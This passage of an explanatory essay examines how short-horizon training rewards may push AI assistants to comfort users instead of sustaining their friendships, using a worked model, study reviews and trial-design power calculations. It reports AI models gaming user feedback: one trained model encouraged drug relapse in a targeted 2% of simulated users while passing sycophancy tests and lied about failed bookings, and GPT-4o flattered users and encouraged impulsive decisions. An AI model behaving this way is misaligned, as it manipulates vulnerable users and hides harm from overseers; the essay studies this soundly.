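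How long that takes depends partly on luck. Suppose that trouble serious enough that Joan would look for help, which is when her support matters most, happens at random about once every three years. The chance that a record of t years contains none is then e^(−t/3), which is about 85% for six months and 51% for two years.

Joan's score falls in week 70, when her father becomes ill and she already needs help. An earlier warning would be more useful, but it would have to come much earlier. If her score had started to drop in week 50 and she had immediately begun seeing a new friend for two hours a week, they would have spent 40 hours together by week 70. By Hall's estimates, that is just about enough for a casual friendship. Calling her sister would be quicker, provided her sister still wants to hear from her, but Joan might find the call harder to make if she had become chronically lonely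 by then.

A developer with a million users wouldn't have to wait for the crisis with Joan's father. If each user had one two-week crisis every three years, about 13,000 would be in crisis in any given fortnight, and the developer could see whose scores fell furthest. Researchers have long studied buffering this way, by comparing many people at one time instead of following one person for years. *Social skills and the stress-protective role of social support* (1986), for instance, studied a large sample of new college students and found that feeling they had support available buffered them against depression under stress.

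But those researchers had asked the students about their support. A developer with only WHO-5 scores and chat logs might find that heavy users of the assistant do worse in a crisis, and would then have to work out whether the assistant had weakened their friendships or people with few friends had used it more from the start.

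## How does a short-horizon reward come to favour comfort over support?

A developer who can't tell whether an assistant is weakening people's friendships can still train it on those people's wellbeing ratings. Whether that training favours comforting Joan or helping her keep her friends depends mainly on how many weeks of ratings the reward counts and how far a rating drops when someone loses support. A small model, whose numbers are all invented, illustrates both effects.

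### Comfort against connection

Suppose Joan rates each week on a scale from 0 to 10, and her rating follows this formula:

rating = 5 + immediate effect + 2 × S

S is her available support, which starts at 1. The immediate effect is whatever the week's conversations do to her mood straight away.

The assistant could follow either of two policies, or general ways of responding. The comforting policy only soothes Joan. It adds 0.3 to her rating every week, but she rings people less, and S shrinks by 1% a week. The connecting policy nudges her towards people, such as by asking whether her sister knows how bad the week has been. That is slightly annoying at midnight, so it lowers her rating by 0.1, but S stays at 1.

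With the connecting policy, Joan's rating is 5 − 0.1 + 2 = 6.9 every week. With the comforting policy, S is 0.99^t in week t, so her rating is 5.3 + 2 × 0.99^t. Subtracting one from the other gives comfort's lead in week t:

lead = 0.4 − 2 × (1 − 0.99^t)

The 0.4 is the difference in immediate effect, and the rest is the effect of the lost support. In week 1 comfort's lead is 0.38. Over the first four weeks it averages 0.35, so a developer who ran a month-long trial would readily choose comfort. The lead disappears once 0.99^t falls below 0.8, which takes ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.99, or about 22.2 weeks. Comfort therefore scores slightly higher in week 22 and lower in every later week.

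A developer who adds up all the ratings has to wait longer, because by week 22 comfort has built up a total lead of about 4 points. The sum of 0.99^t over the first T weeks is 99 × (1 − 0.99^T), so the total lead is:

total lead = 198 × (1 − 0.99^T) − 1.6 × T

This reaches zero at about week 45. Over two years, comfort ends up 38 points behind.

| Week | Support left under comfort | Comfort's lead that week | Comfort's total lead so far |
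|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | +0.38 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.96 | +0.32 | +1.4 |
| 22 | 0.80 | 0.00 | +4.1 |
| 45 | 0.64 | −0.33 | 0.0 |
| 104 | 0.35 | −0.90 | −38.0 |

The result is sensitive to the 1% weekly rate of loss. At that rate, half of Joan's support is gone in 69 weeks. This is roughly how fast the English school-leavers lost friends from their inner layer, just after a major change in their lives. The Dutch adults lost confidants and helpers more slowly, at closer to 0.2% a week. At that rate, comfort would score higher every week for 111 weeks, so even a developer who compared the two policies after two years would pick the wrong one.

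### Counting later weeks for less

So far every week has counted equally. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that pushes up a reward, engineers often multiply each later period's reward by a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1. Week 1 then counts in full, week 2 counts γ, week 3 counts γ², and so on. If the ratings go on indefinitely, comfort's total lead becomes:

discounted lead = 1.98 ÷ (1 − 0.99γ) − 1.6 ÷ (1 − γ)

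Setting this to zero and multiplying out gives 0.396γ = 0.38, so γ is about 0.96. The connecting policy scores higher only if the weekly discount factor is above that value. At 0.9, comfort stays about 2 points ahead, but at 0.99 it is more than 60 points behind.

A weekly discount factor of 0.96 gives a rating half a year away about a third of the weight of today's, which seems reasonable. But a developer might well discount by the reply instead of by the week. If Joan gets 50 replies a week, a factor of 0.99 per reply is only 0.61 per week, and the connecting policy loses badly. To reach 0.96 per week, the factor per reply would have to be about 0.9992.

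### The same Joan, one week at a time

The comparison so far has been between Joan after months of comfort and Joan after months of nudging. A developer who tests each policy on a separate group of users for long enough would see comfort fall behind, but one who credits each week's rating only to that week's conversations never makes that comparison.

With a one-week attribution window, training compares how comfort and a nudge would each affect Joan's rating this week, given the support she has left. If she starts the week with support S, comfort brings her rating to 5.3 + 2 × 0.99 × S and a nudge brings it to 4.9 + 2 × S, so comfort leads by 0.4 − 0.02 × S. That lead is 0.38 when her support is intact and 0.39 when half of it has gone. Comfort therefore gets the higher rating in weeks 1, 23 and 104, and training keeps favouring it while Joan's ratings fall.

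The loss from one week of comfort is only 0.02 points, but it recurs in every later week unless she rebuilds the support. After 20 weeks the losses cancel the 0.4 points that comfort gained, but the attribution window for that first week has long since closed.

This can happen even if the developer sincerely wants Joan to have friends and the assistant has no plan to keep her to itself. If replies that end by asking about her sister score slightly lower on average, each round of training makes them rarer, until the assistant mostly stops asking.

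This argument is weakest in assuming that a nudge lowers the week's rating. Joan might ring her sister on Thursday, have a good laugh, and rate the week higher on Sunday because of it. If the nudge raised her rating by more than comfort did, a one-week reward would favour connection, and no one would need a longer horizon. That may often be the case for people whose friends are pleasant and easy to reach. A one-week reward is more likely to favour comfort when calls are awkward at first or help only much later.

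### A rating that barely registers the loss

Now change the weight on S from 2 to 0.2 and leave everything else as it was. Comfort's lead over connection in week t becomes:

lead = 0.4 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.99^t)

Even if Joan lost all her support, the second part could not exceed 0.2, so comfort scores higher every week, at every horizon and with every discount factor. After two years her support has fallen by 65%, as before, and comfort is 34 points ahead. A third year of ratings would only add to that lead, so a longer window cannot fix a measure that hardly responds to lost support.

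Comfort falls behind support only if the weight is above 0.4, and weights slightly above that make little practical difference. With a weight of 1, comfort leads in weekly ratings for 50 weeks and in total ratings for about 110, so a developer who added up two years of ratings would still choose comfort.

The realistic weight depends on what the questionnaire asks and how support affects mood. Suppose support acts mainly as a buffer, with the earlier invented losses of 1 point out of 100 in a calm fortnight and 16 in a bad one. With one bad fortnight every three years, the average loss is about 1.2 points, or 0.12 on Joan's ten-point scale. That is well under 0.4, because the crisis barely affects the reward once it is averaged with so many calm fortnights.

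The model shows what a reward would favour if comforting replies eroded support at an assumed rate. It isn't evidence that they do, and nobody has measured the rate. If Joan's support fell to 0.8 and no further, comfort would never score lower, even with the original weight of 2. That might be fine if the rating captures most of what she cares about. A real assistant could also do both, by calming her at midnight and asking about her sister the next morning.

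### What developers train on now

No developer has publicly described training an assistant on weekly wellbeing scores. Companies disclose little about their rewards, so one might be doing it privately, but the published accounts suggest otherwise. According to Anderson and colleagues, existing alignment approaches do not target long-term wellbeing in post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text.

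Most of the human feedback that developers describe concerns single replies or single conversations, a shorter horizon than Joan's week. It gives roughly zero weight to the support available to her, because a thumbs-up at ten past midnight can't depend on whether her sister rings in June.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about which conversations people approve of. The study examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, looking for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user into false beliefs, or if the user hands over moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. In one common pattern, the assistant wrote complete messages to a romantic interest or relative, and the user apparently sent them unchanged.

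Conversations with moderate or severe potential of this kind got a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. But the approval rate was well below average when users had sent a message that Claude drafted, or acted on its judgment, and the conversation showed signs that this had gone wrong. These users often came back to write that they regretted it. So the consequences affected the rating when they appeared before the conversation ended. Where users had adopted a false belief and apparently hadn't noticed, approval stayed above average.

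The study by Sharma and colleagues is only indirectly about friendship. They did not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, and they can't know how the same users would have rated a different reply. A person may also have good reasons to like a message that someone else drafted.

For training, it matters more whether the bias in raw thumbs ratings survives in the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (their term for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 synthetic prompts to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 32 replies to each, and selected those the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strictly for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering replies.

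That result doesn't fit the simplest version of the worry, that any reward built on human preferences pushes steadily towards whatever pleases people. But it isn't very reassuring, because a reward that favours neither comfort nor support won't correct an assistant that already leans towards comfort. The prompts were artificial and the model grading the replies was inconsistent, so the real effect could differ somewhat in either direction.

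### Training on hearts

Meta has tried something closer to rewarding warmth directly. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart on a reply, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict these hearts and added its score to two existing rewards, for helpfulness and safety.

They chose hearts partly because hearts seemed to predict long-term satisfaction. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day replies that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI between days 8 and 14. Two weeks is a long time in product testing, but in the worked example comfort is still well ahead of support at that point.

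The helpfulness and safety rewards had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Han and colleagues compared a version with no weight on hearts to versions with weights of 0.1 and 0.3, testing each on at least a million prompts from real users. The share of replies with a heart rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one, but the helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, the conversations where a short-sighted reward would matter most for Joan.

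Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the stronger version also kept saying goodbye, sometimes in reply to gibberish. This doesn't fit the picture of an assistant that tries to keep its users talking. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, and the model learned that correlation in training. In one published example, the original reply asked an unhappy user what was wrong, while the higher-scoring reply offered some reassurance and a list of places to find help.

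A reward for feeling good in the moment favours any behaviour that correlates with the measured signal. That behaviour may be a cheerful tone, a premature goodbye or even a referral, so the reward doesn't necessarily produce longer conversations or more dependence. Nobody checked whether the users in these tests saw more or less of their friends.

Han and colleagues propose optimising in future for retention, engagement and trust, but warn that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a reply. Retention would also be a poor measure of Joan's wellbeing, because she will have more reason to open the app every night if her sister stops calling and her college friends drift away.

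### What happened with GPT-4o

The flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case of short-term feedback going wrong in a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains more fully why nobody stopped the release.

Before launch, the standard tests looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no figures to support this, and OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. Its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of that process either. The company decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

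OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Besides flattering people, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The A/B test was meant to check the training, but it relied on much the same kind of signal as the new thumbs-up reward. If a reward favours comfort because it measures only the next few days, a test that also measures only a few days will favour comfort too. In the worked example, comfort scores higher than support in every comparison that ends before week 22, in both training and testing.

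OpenAI caught the problem within days because anyone reading the replies could see the flattery. If an assistant gradually asked less often about someone's sister, the change would be much harder to notice, since each reply would still look kind.

We can learn little about relationships from this episode, because the update was in general use for only a few days and OpenAI reported no measurements of its effect on anyone's friendships. The main reward had worked until the other changes weakened it, so a bias in user feedback can apparently be contained for quite a while if that feedback makes up a small enough part of the total reward.

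### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when nothing holds the bias in check. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by 2026 standards, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers then trained the model to produce more of what the simulated users liked.

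In one setting, users came to a chatbot therapist with a strong wish to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and gave good ratings if the chatbot supported them. It almost never did at the start, but within a few rounds it was encouraging them.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users respond this way, and described most of the rest as independent people who could make their own decisions. The model learned to distinguish the two groups using the information it had about each user. It gave sensible advice to the 98% and encouraged the 2%. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were the same as before training.

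Judging an assistant by its average effect can miss harm to a minority of users. Suppose most users appreciate being asked about their friends and a few find it intolerable. Training on their ratings could produce an assistant that asks the first group about their friends and only soothes the second. The people who are closest to no longer calling anyone may well be in the second group.

The obvious fixes did not work reliably. Mixing safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful replies, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In a setting where users wanted to book a ticket and the booking system failed, this filter stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot began talking users out of the trip instead.

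During training, the model was rewarded only for ratings. When the researchers let the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They do not treat this as proof that the model intended to manipulate, because such written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

The main limitation is that Williams and colleagues wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation. Their experiments show that training can find and exploit a weakness in the feedback, but they don't measure how many real people would reward an assistant for bad advice or for never mentioning their friends. The therapy conversations were also only one exchange long, and training that looked up to ten steps ahead was too unstable to make the assistant's behaviour noticeably worse, so the study doesn't show what happens over months.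 The researchers do list short-sightedness as one reason real feedback goes wrong, since a user may approve of a reply long before its bad effects appear.

### What the companies say they want

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company added that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. It cares more about whether people got what they came for, and says less time in the product is often a good sign. It also introduced break reminders during long sessions and said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

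In the same statement, OpenAI says it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That measure is sensible for someone who uses it to read lab results or plan a party, but ambiguous for Joan. She returns every night, which could mean that the assistant helps her a great deal, or that she no longer has anyone else she would talk to at that hour.

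Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have, says Claude should be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's Amanda Askell explains the company's view of sycophancy. She thinks it is fine to tell people something hard to hear, as long as it isn't harsh, because this can be a way of caring about them.

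These aims could matter a good deal in training. As Sharma and colleagues point out, developers no longer rely on human ratings alone and now often generate training examples from a written description of how the model should behave. If that description includes taking an interest in a user's friends, the assistant may do so even though users don't reward it. But beyond stating these aims, OpenAI doesn't specify in its two statements which later outcomes it tracks or how much they weigh in the reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the reward's time horizon has changed since April 2025.

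### Is short-sighted training the problem?

Two recent papers treat the short horizon as a general fault in how developers train assistants. One, *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), is by Denton, Davani and colleagues, most of whom work at Google. They use "alignment myopia" to mean a narrow focus on what users prefer immediately, with too little attention to what follows. They argue that training registers immediate effects more readily than later ones. When an AI companion relieves someone's loneliness, the relief appears at once in ratings and usage, but neither shows whether that person's friendships are better or worse a year later.

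Denton and colleagues describe how assistants could harm relationships. People who let an assistant solve their disputes get less practice at solving them. An assistant that always agrees and never needs anything can make ordinary friends seem like hard work, and some people may then withdraw. Denton and colleagues also describe the opposite outcome, in which someone rehearses a difficult conversation with an assistant and goes into the real one with more confidence. They don't claim that training is the only cause of the harms they list. Their paper is a synthesis of other people's research and has no new data on how often either outcome occurs.

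The most useful warning comes from recommender systems, the software that decides what people see on social media and video sites. Platforms first optimised for clicks and likes, found that these often diverged from what users wanted in the longer run, and moved towards "long-term value". In practice they mostly measured that value by whether users stayed. The horizon was longer, but the measure still didn't capture addiction or weaker relationships. The worked example with a weight of 0.2 on support has the same problem.

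Anderson and colleagues put more of the blame on business incentives. Usage-based pricing and retention targets reward a company for keeping people in conversation, even when they would be better off talking less. They also think developers have given assistants a single role, a concierge who does as asked, when people with personal problems may want something more like a coach. They propose an optional mode that developers would train and evaluate for long-term wellbeing.

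Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that preference training has produced assistants that people find useful and pleasant, and that an assistant that keeps bringing up a user's sister could easily become insufferable. They accept that immediate preference is a good enough target for coding or summarising a document, and would leave the default mode alone. Others might say that developers should leave training as it is and handle personal conversations through product features such as break reminders or a choice of modes. They answer that if training rewards approval, these features will have to counteract the model's behaviour.

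That answer assumes that preference training pushes models towards approval. OpenAI's experience supports this for raw user ratings, as do the extra thumbs-ups that Sharma and colleagues found. Their test of Anthropic's preference model doesn't support it, because the model pushed neither towards approval nor away from it. The effect probably varies a great deal between companies, depending on how much of the reward comes directly from users. If so, product features might be enough for some assistants and far from enough for others.

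According to both papers, developers lack the evidence they need for a better reward. Denton and colleagues point out that diary studies and panels that follow the same people for years are hard to run at scale. Even in a good study, it is hard to trace a change in someone's friendships to a particular habit of the model when that person has also changed jobs, moved house or had a baby. The results also usually arrive after the developer has finished training the model, too late to affect it.

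## How long must a study run, and what must it ask, to detect a slow decline?

Long studies are expensive, but a short study with more people can rarely replace one when the decline is gradual. A few weeks of ratings contain very little information about the long-term trend, and even a perfect measurement of those weeks might show an improvement during a longer decline.

### Four weeks against two years

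Suppose researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either an ordinary AI assistant or a version that encourages people to see their friends. Every Sunday, each volunteer rates their friendships from 0 to 10. The first group's ratings fall behind the second group's by 0.005 points a week, or about half a point in two years. Bad nights, good news and careless answers add random noise to each rating, with a standard deviation of 1 point. These numbers are invented for illustration.

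The researchers fit a straight line to each volunteer's ratings and compare the average slopes. If a volunteer gives n equally spaced ratings, and the noise is independent from week to week with variance σ², the fitted slope has a variance of:

V = 12σ² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

For a long series, the variance of the estimated slope is close to 12σ² ÷ n³, so doubling the length of the study cuts it to about an eighth. Collecting twice as many ratings over the original period would only halve it. The rest of the gain comes from spreading the ratings over twice the time, because a one-point error tilts a long trend line much less than a short one.

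With 4 ratings, V is 0.2, so the fitted slope is typically off by about 0.45 points a week, about 90 times the difference the researchers are looking for. With 104 ratings, the typical error is about 0.003 points a week, which is smaller than that difference.

The volunteers' true slopes also vary, since some people are making friends while others are losing them. Let these slopes have a standard deviation τ of 0.01 points a week. The trial then needs:

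people per arm = 2 × 2.8² × (τ² + V) ÷ 0.005²

The 2.8 is the usual figure for a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power) and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Ratings from each person | Typical error in one person's slope (points a week) | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 4, weekly | 0.45 | 125,500 |
| 12, weekly | 0.084 | 4,450 |
| 52, weekly | 0.0092 | 117 |
| 104, weekly | 0.0033 | 70 |
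| 4, at the start and after 6, 12 and 24 months | 0.013 | 169 |
| 2, two years apart | 0.014 | 179 |

The first and fifth rows both use four ratings per person, but the trial in the first row needs over 700 times as many people. Two ratings do nearly as well as four if they are two years apart. *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* similarly concludes that, in general, two measurements can capture a steady change very well if the questionnaire is reliable and enough time has passed.

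A second year of weekly ratings reduces the number of people needed by less than the first, because by then most of the uncertainty comes from real differences between the volunteers. Even with endless ratings, the trial would need 63 people per arm. *Effects of Study Duration, Frequency of Observation, and Sample Size on Power* (Raudenbush and Liu, 2001) shows more generally that longer or more frequent measurement raises power only up to a limit, which depends on how much people's rates of change vary, whereas adding people can raise it towards 100%.

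A more realistic example uses data from yearly interviews with American adolescents to plan a trial of a programme against antisocial attitudes. With 238 participants and five interviews each, the trial would have 31% power if the interviews covered two years, 61% if they covered four, and 80% if they covered eight. Longer studies also help in brain research. *Reliability of structural brain change in cognitively healthy adult samples* estimates that detecting a modest correlation with brain change takes 565 people if each has three scans over two years, but only 139 if the scans cover six years.

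Even a company with millions of users, which could recruit 125,500 people per arm, would still need a longer study, because the true difference grows by only 0.015 points over four weekly ratings. If a new version of the assistant raised ratings by 0.05 points for its first few weeks because it was new, that effect would hide the decline. In the earlier worked example, a very large four-week trial would only have measured comfort's early lead more precisely.

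### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes a steady decline. Among the English school-leavers, friendships lost most of their closeness in the first eight months. If a decline levels off like that, later ratings add less than the table suggests, and if it starts only after a year, a one-year study will miss it. Raudenbush and Liu similarly warn about extending a study beyond the period with evidence of steady change.

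It also assumes that one week's noise doesn't carry over into the next, which is unlikely. A bad month at work lowers several ratings in a row, and WHO-5 forms filled in on consecutive Sundays even cover one week in common. If the noise in neighbouring weeks had a correlation of 0.5, with weaker correlations between weeks further apart, the one-year trial would need about 210 people per arm instead of 117, and the two-year trial about 82 instead of 70.

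Finally, the table assumes that everyone answers every form and that their answers mean the same thing throughout the two years. The second assumption can fail if people get used to having fewer friends or if the questionnaire is poor.

### When "no significant effect" says very little

Suppose the four-week trial has 100 people per arm and finds no significant difference. The 95% confidence interval, the range of slopes reasonably compatible with the data, would extend about 0.12 points a week on either side of the estimate. Over two years, that is about 13 points either way on a ten-point scale, so the result would be compatible with a severe decline, a large improvement or no change. If the same 100 people per arm gave weekly ratings for two years, the interval would extend only about 0.3 points either way over the whole period, which is narrow enough to be informative.

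*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. With about 90 people per arm and a single comparison at the end, a trial has 80% power only for differences of about 0.4 of a standard deviation or more. The result is therefore decent evidence against a large effect within three weeks, but almost no evidence about a decline of half a point over two years.

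Researchers can make a null result more informative by deciding beforehand how large a decline would matter. If the whole confidence interval for the decline lies below that size, the study gives some reassurance. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

Short trials can still detect changes that happen quickly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, one group for 14 days and the other for one day. They found differences in loneliness and social contact within two weeks. But taking an assistant away is a sudden change, and its effects may appear much faster than those of gradually coming to rely on one.

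### People who stop answering

Short trials of smartphone chatbots for mental health lose about 14% of their participants, compared with 17% across trials of all lengths, according to *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*. Studies that last for years usually lose more. In a study of 913 Norwegian mothers, 17% had dropped out after one year and 56% after fifteen (Gustavson, von Soest and colleagues, 2012, *Attrition and generalizability in longitudinal studies*).

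If people dropped out at random, researchers could make up for it by recruiting more at the start. The problem is worse if the people who leave are the ones whose friendships are failing. Say 20 of the 100 people in one arm lose 2 points of support and the other 80 lose nothing, for an average loss of 0.4 points. If ten of those 20 stop answering, the average loss among the remaining 90 is 0.22 points, which understates the true average by almost half.

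The evidence on whether isolated people are more likely to drop out of studies is mixed. *Reciprocal effects between loneliness and sleep disturbances from adolescence to mid-adulthood*, which draws on a large Norwegian health survey, reports that people who dropped out between adolescence and early adulthood had started with fewer close friendships and taken less part in organised groups. Among the Norwegian mothers, however, support from partners, family and friends at the start didn't predict who would drop out, and after one year the more sociable mothers were more likely to have done so. Neither result covers friendships that people lost after they dropped out.

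Gustavson and colleagues also simulated thousands of samples with known true values. Averages became biased even when few people left and leaving depended only weakly on the outcome. The link between an early factor and a later outcome became biased only when leaving depended on both the factor and the outcome. In a trial, the early factor is the arm. So if lonely people leave both arms at the same rate, the researchers will underestimate how lonely participants have become, but the difference between the arms should be roughly right. That difference will be wrong if, for example, lonely people mostly leave the arm with the less comforting assistant.

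In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 85.9% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, against 74.3% of the one-day group. Money may be one reason, as the 14-day group could earn a bonus of $80 and the one-day group only $5.71. The researchers adjusted for the missing people in two ways and got similar results. Such adjustments rely on information participants gave before they left, so they can't fully correct for someone who lost a friend in the second week and stopped answering because of it.

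### Compared with whom?

Events such as the illness of Joan's father also affect the ratings. If researchers followed only people who use an assistant, a cluster of illnesses, an exam season or a hard winter could look like an effect of the AI. Random assignment spreads such events about evenly across the arms, so they don't systematically favour either one. They still add noise, which is another reason to recruit more people than the table suggests.

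The meaning of a result also depends on the comparison group. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 new university students texted a fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students reported less negative mood after the chatbot than after journaling, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. If journaling had been the only comparison, the chatbot would have seemed a harmless way to feel a little better. The texting group showed that students could have spent that time becoming less lonely.

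The most obvious long-term comparison is with people who don't use AI, but they are becoming hard to find and may differ from users in many other ways. Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers will increasingly need to pay existing users to stop, as their own trial did. However, everyone in that trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depend on it most were probably missing. Nearly a fifth of those who finished in the 14-day group used an assistant when they shouldn't have. At the same rate, keeping one person off AI for two years would cost over $4,000, and many more people would presumably use it anyway.

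### Questions about other people

A study that lasts long enough can still miss changes in people's relationships if it asks only about mood. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state or general psychological wellbeing. But their loneliness fell by about 0.10 of a standard deviation more than the other group's, their social support rose by about as much, and they saw more people in person.

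Frequency of contact is the easiest thing to ask about. Joan could report how many people she spoke to yesterday, or when she last spoke to her sister. Questions about named people detect a slow loss better, because a count of yesterday's conversations can stay the same while one person replaces another. But contact alone can't establish closeness, as the students who lived at home during university showed.

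The Lubben Social Network Scale comes closer to measuring available support. Its six-item version, as worded in *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, asks how many relatives the person sees or hears from at least once a month, how many they could call on for help, and how many they feel at ease talking to about private matters. The other three items repeat these questions for friends. Each answer scores from 0 for "none" to 5 for "nine or more", giving a total out of 30. A total below 12 suggests social isolation. *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation* explains that such a score means having, on average, fewer than two people for each kind of tie.

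*Performance of an abbreviated version of the Lubben Social Network Scale* (Lubben, Blozik and colleagues, 2006) tested the short scale as a way to find isolated older people who might need help. The scale classed 20% of those in Hamburg, 15% in London and 11% in the Swiss town of Solothurn as at risk. Rough answers are good enough for that purpose, but they make it hard to catch a decline early, because "five to eight" is a single answer. Joan could go from eight friends she would call for help to five without losing a point. Her sister would also count fully in June, since two calls are more than one a month. Asking for the exact number, or better still the names, would fix most of this.

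The UCLA Loneliness Scale asks how often a person has feelings such as being left out or having nobody to turn to. In *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness*, Maes, Qualter and colleagues (2022) classified 11 of its 20 items as concerning a lack of company or belonging and 7 as concerning a lack of close ties. They thought the other two, one of which is "I am an outgoing person", didn't measure loneliness at all. Nearly all the items refer to "people" in general. If Joan has started confiding in a colleague, this usefully keeps ordinary turnover from registering as harm, but the scale also can't show that her sister in particular has drifted away.

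Maes and colleagues report that loneliness scores taken a few weeks apart correlate at about 0.83. This implies a random error of nearly 0.6 of a standard deviation in the difference between two scores, which is small enough for comparing large groups but too large for judging whether one person has become a little lonelier. They also report a study of Canadian adults in which the items didn't relate to loneliness in the same way two weeks later, so some changes in the score may come from people reading the questions differently.

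The De Jong Gierveld scale may be a better choice for long studies. Its six-item version passed a stricter test of the same kind over nine years in the Netherlands. The full version includes statements such as "I can call on my friends whenever I need them". Its usual scoring loses a good deal of information because it counts both "more or less" and "no" as lonely answers to that statement. Someone who slid from one to the other would get the same score, so researchers should keep the original answers.

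None of these scales includes a question about what the person did the last time something went wrong. Researchers could ask, "When something last upset you, who did you tell first?" and allow "nobody" and "an AI assistant" as answers. Joan's answer would show whether she still takes her troubles to people. If she were asked only whether she *could*, she might not notice that she had stopped. The answer will be noisy because it depends on a single event, and it may be out of date for someone who has had a quiet few months.

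All these questions go to Joan, who may be wrong about her sister. Researchers could also ask the sister a few questions, such as when Joan last asked her for help and whether she would still come at short notice. Joan would have to agree to this, and she would probably name people she gets on with. So researchers should collect the names at the start and return to the same people later, even if Joan no longer mentions them. A form asking about Joan might also prompt her sister to ring, which would make the study less like ordinary life.

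Phone records and movement sensors avoid some problems with memory, but they can't replace questionnaires yet. The studies reviewed in *Sensor-Based Assessment of Social Isolation and Loneliness in Older Adults* check sensor data against questionnaires such as the UCLA Loneliness Scale, so they still rely on questionnaires to define loneliness.

### A workable two-year trial

A realistic trial would recruit adults who already talk to an AI assistant about their personal lives. Half would keep the standard assistant, and half would get a version that asks about their friends and family and sometimes suggests contacting them. The researchers wouldn't have to pay anyone to give up AI, but the trial would compare only two assistant designs and couldn't show how AI in general affects friendships. A third group, paid not to discuss personal problems with AI for the first six months, would help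 show this, though some members wouldn't comply.

Developers will replace the underlying model several times in two years. The trial should therefore hold constant how each version handles personal conversations, and move both groups to any new model on the same day.

At the start, each participant would name the people they feel close to and those they could call in a crisis. After 6, 12 and 24 months, they would answer the same questions about the same people and add any new ones. They would also answer the Lubben questions with exact numbers, complete the short De Jong Gierveld scale, and say whom they last confided in. Two of the people they named at the start would fill in a short form. Participants would also complete the WHO-5 every Sunday, so the researchers could check whether the weekly scores predicted any of the results from the longer questionnaires.

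Weekly forms are a burden, and Raudenbush and Liu warn that frequent measurement can influence people's answers. To check for this effect, a random half of each group could fill in the WHO-5 monthly instead.

With the invented numbers from the table, a study that measures relationships four times over two years needs 169 people per arm. If 40% left by the end, it would have to start with about 280 per arm. If the true difference were also half as large, it would need four times as many, or more than 1,100 per arm. The real noise in these measures could be larger or smaller than 1 point, so a pilot study should come first.

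The researchers should also set aside some money for finding people who stop answering. A five-minute phone call would be enough to ask them who they have spoken to lately and who they would ring in an emergency. Reaching even half of them would show whether they had lost more friends than the people who stayed in the study.

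## What have studies lasting up to a month found?

The randomised experiments closest to the trial just outlined are far shorter, lasting from a single conversation to four weeks. They can hardly detect a slow decline, but they can show whether the conversations people enjoy or rate highly also change how they feel about their friends and families. Several found small changes of this kind, though the results depend a good deal on what the researchers compared the AI with.

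### After a quarrel

In the simplest experiments, people talk to an AI once and then answer questions about someone they know. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They randomly gave each person either a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed what the person had done, or one that disapproved of it.

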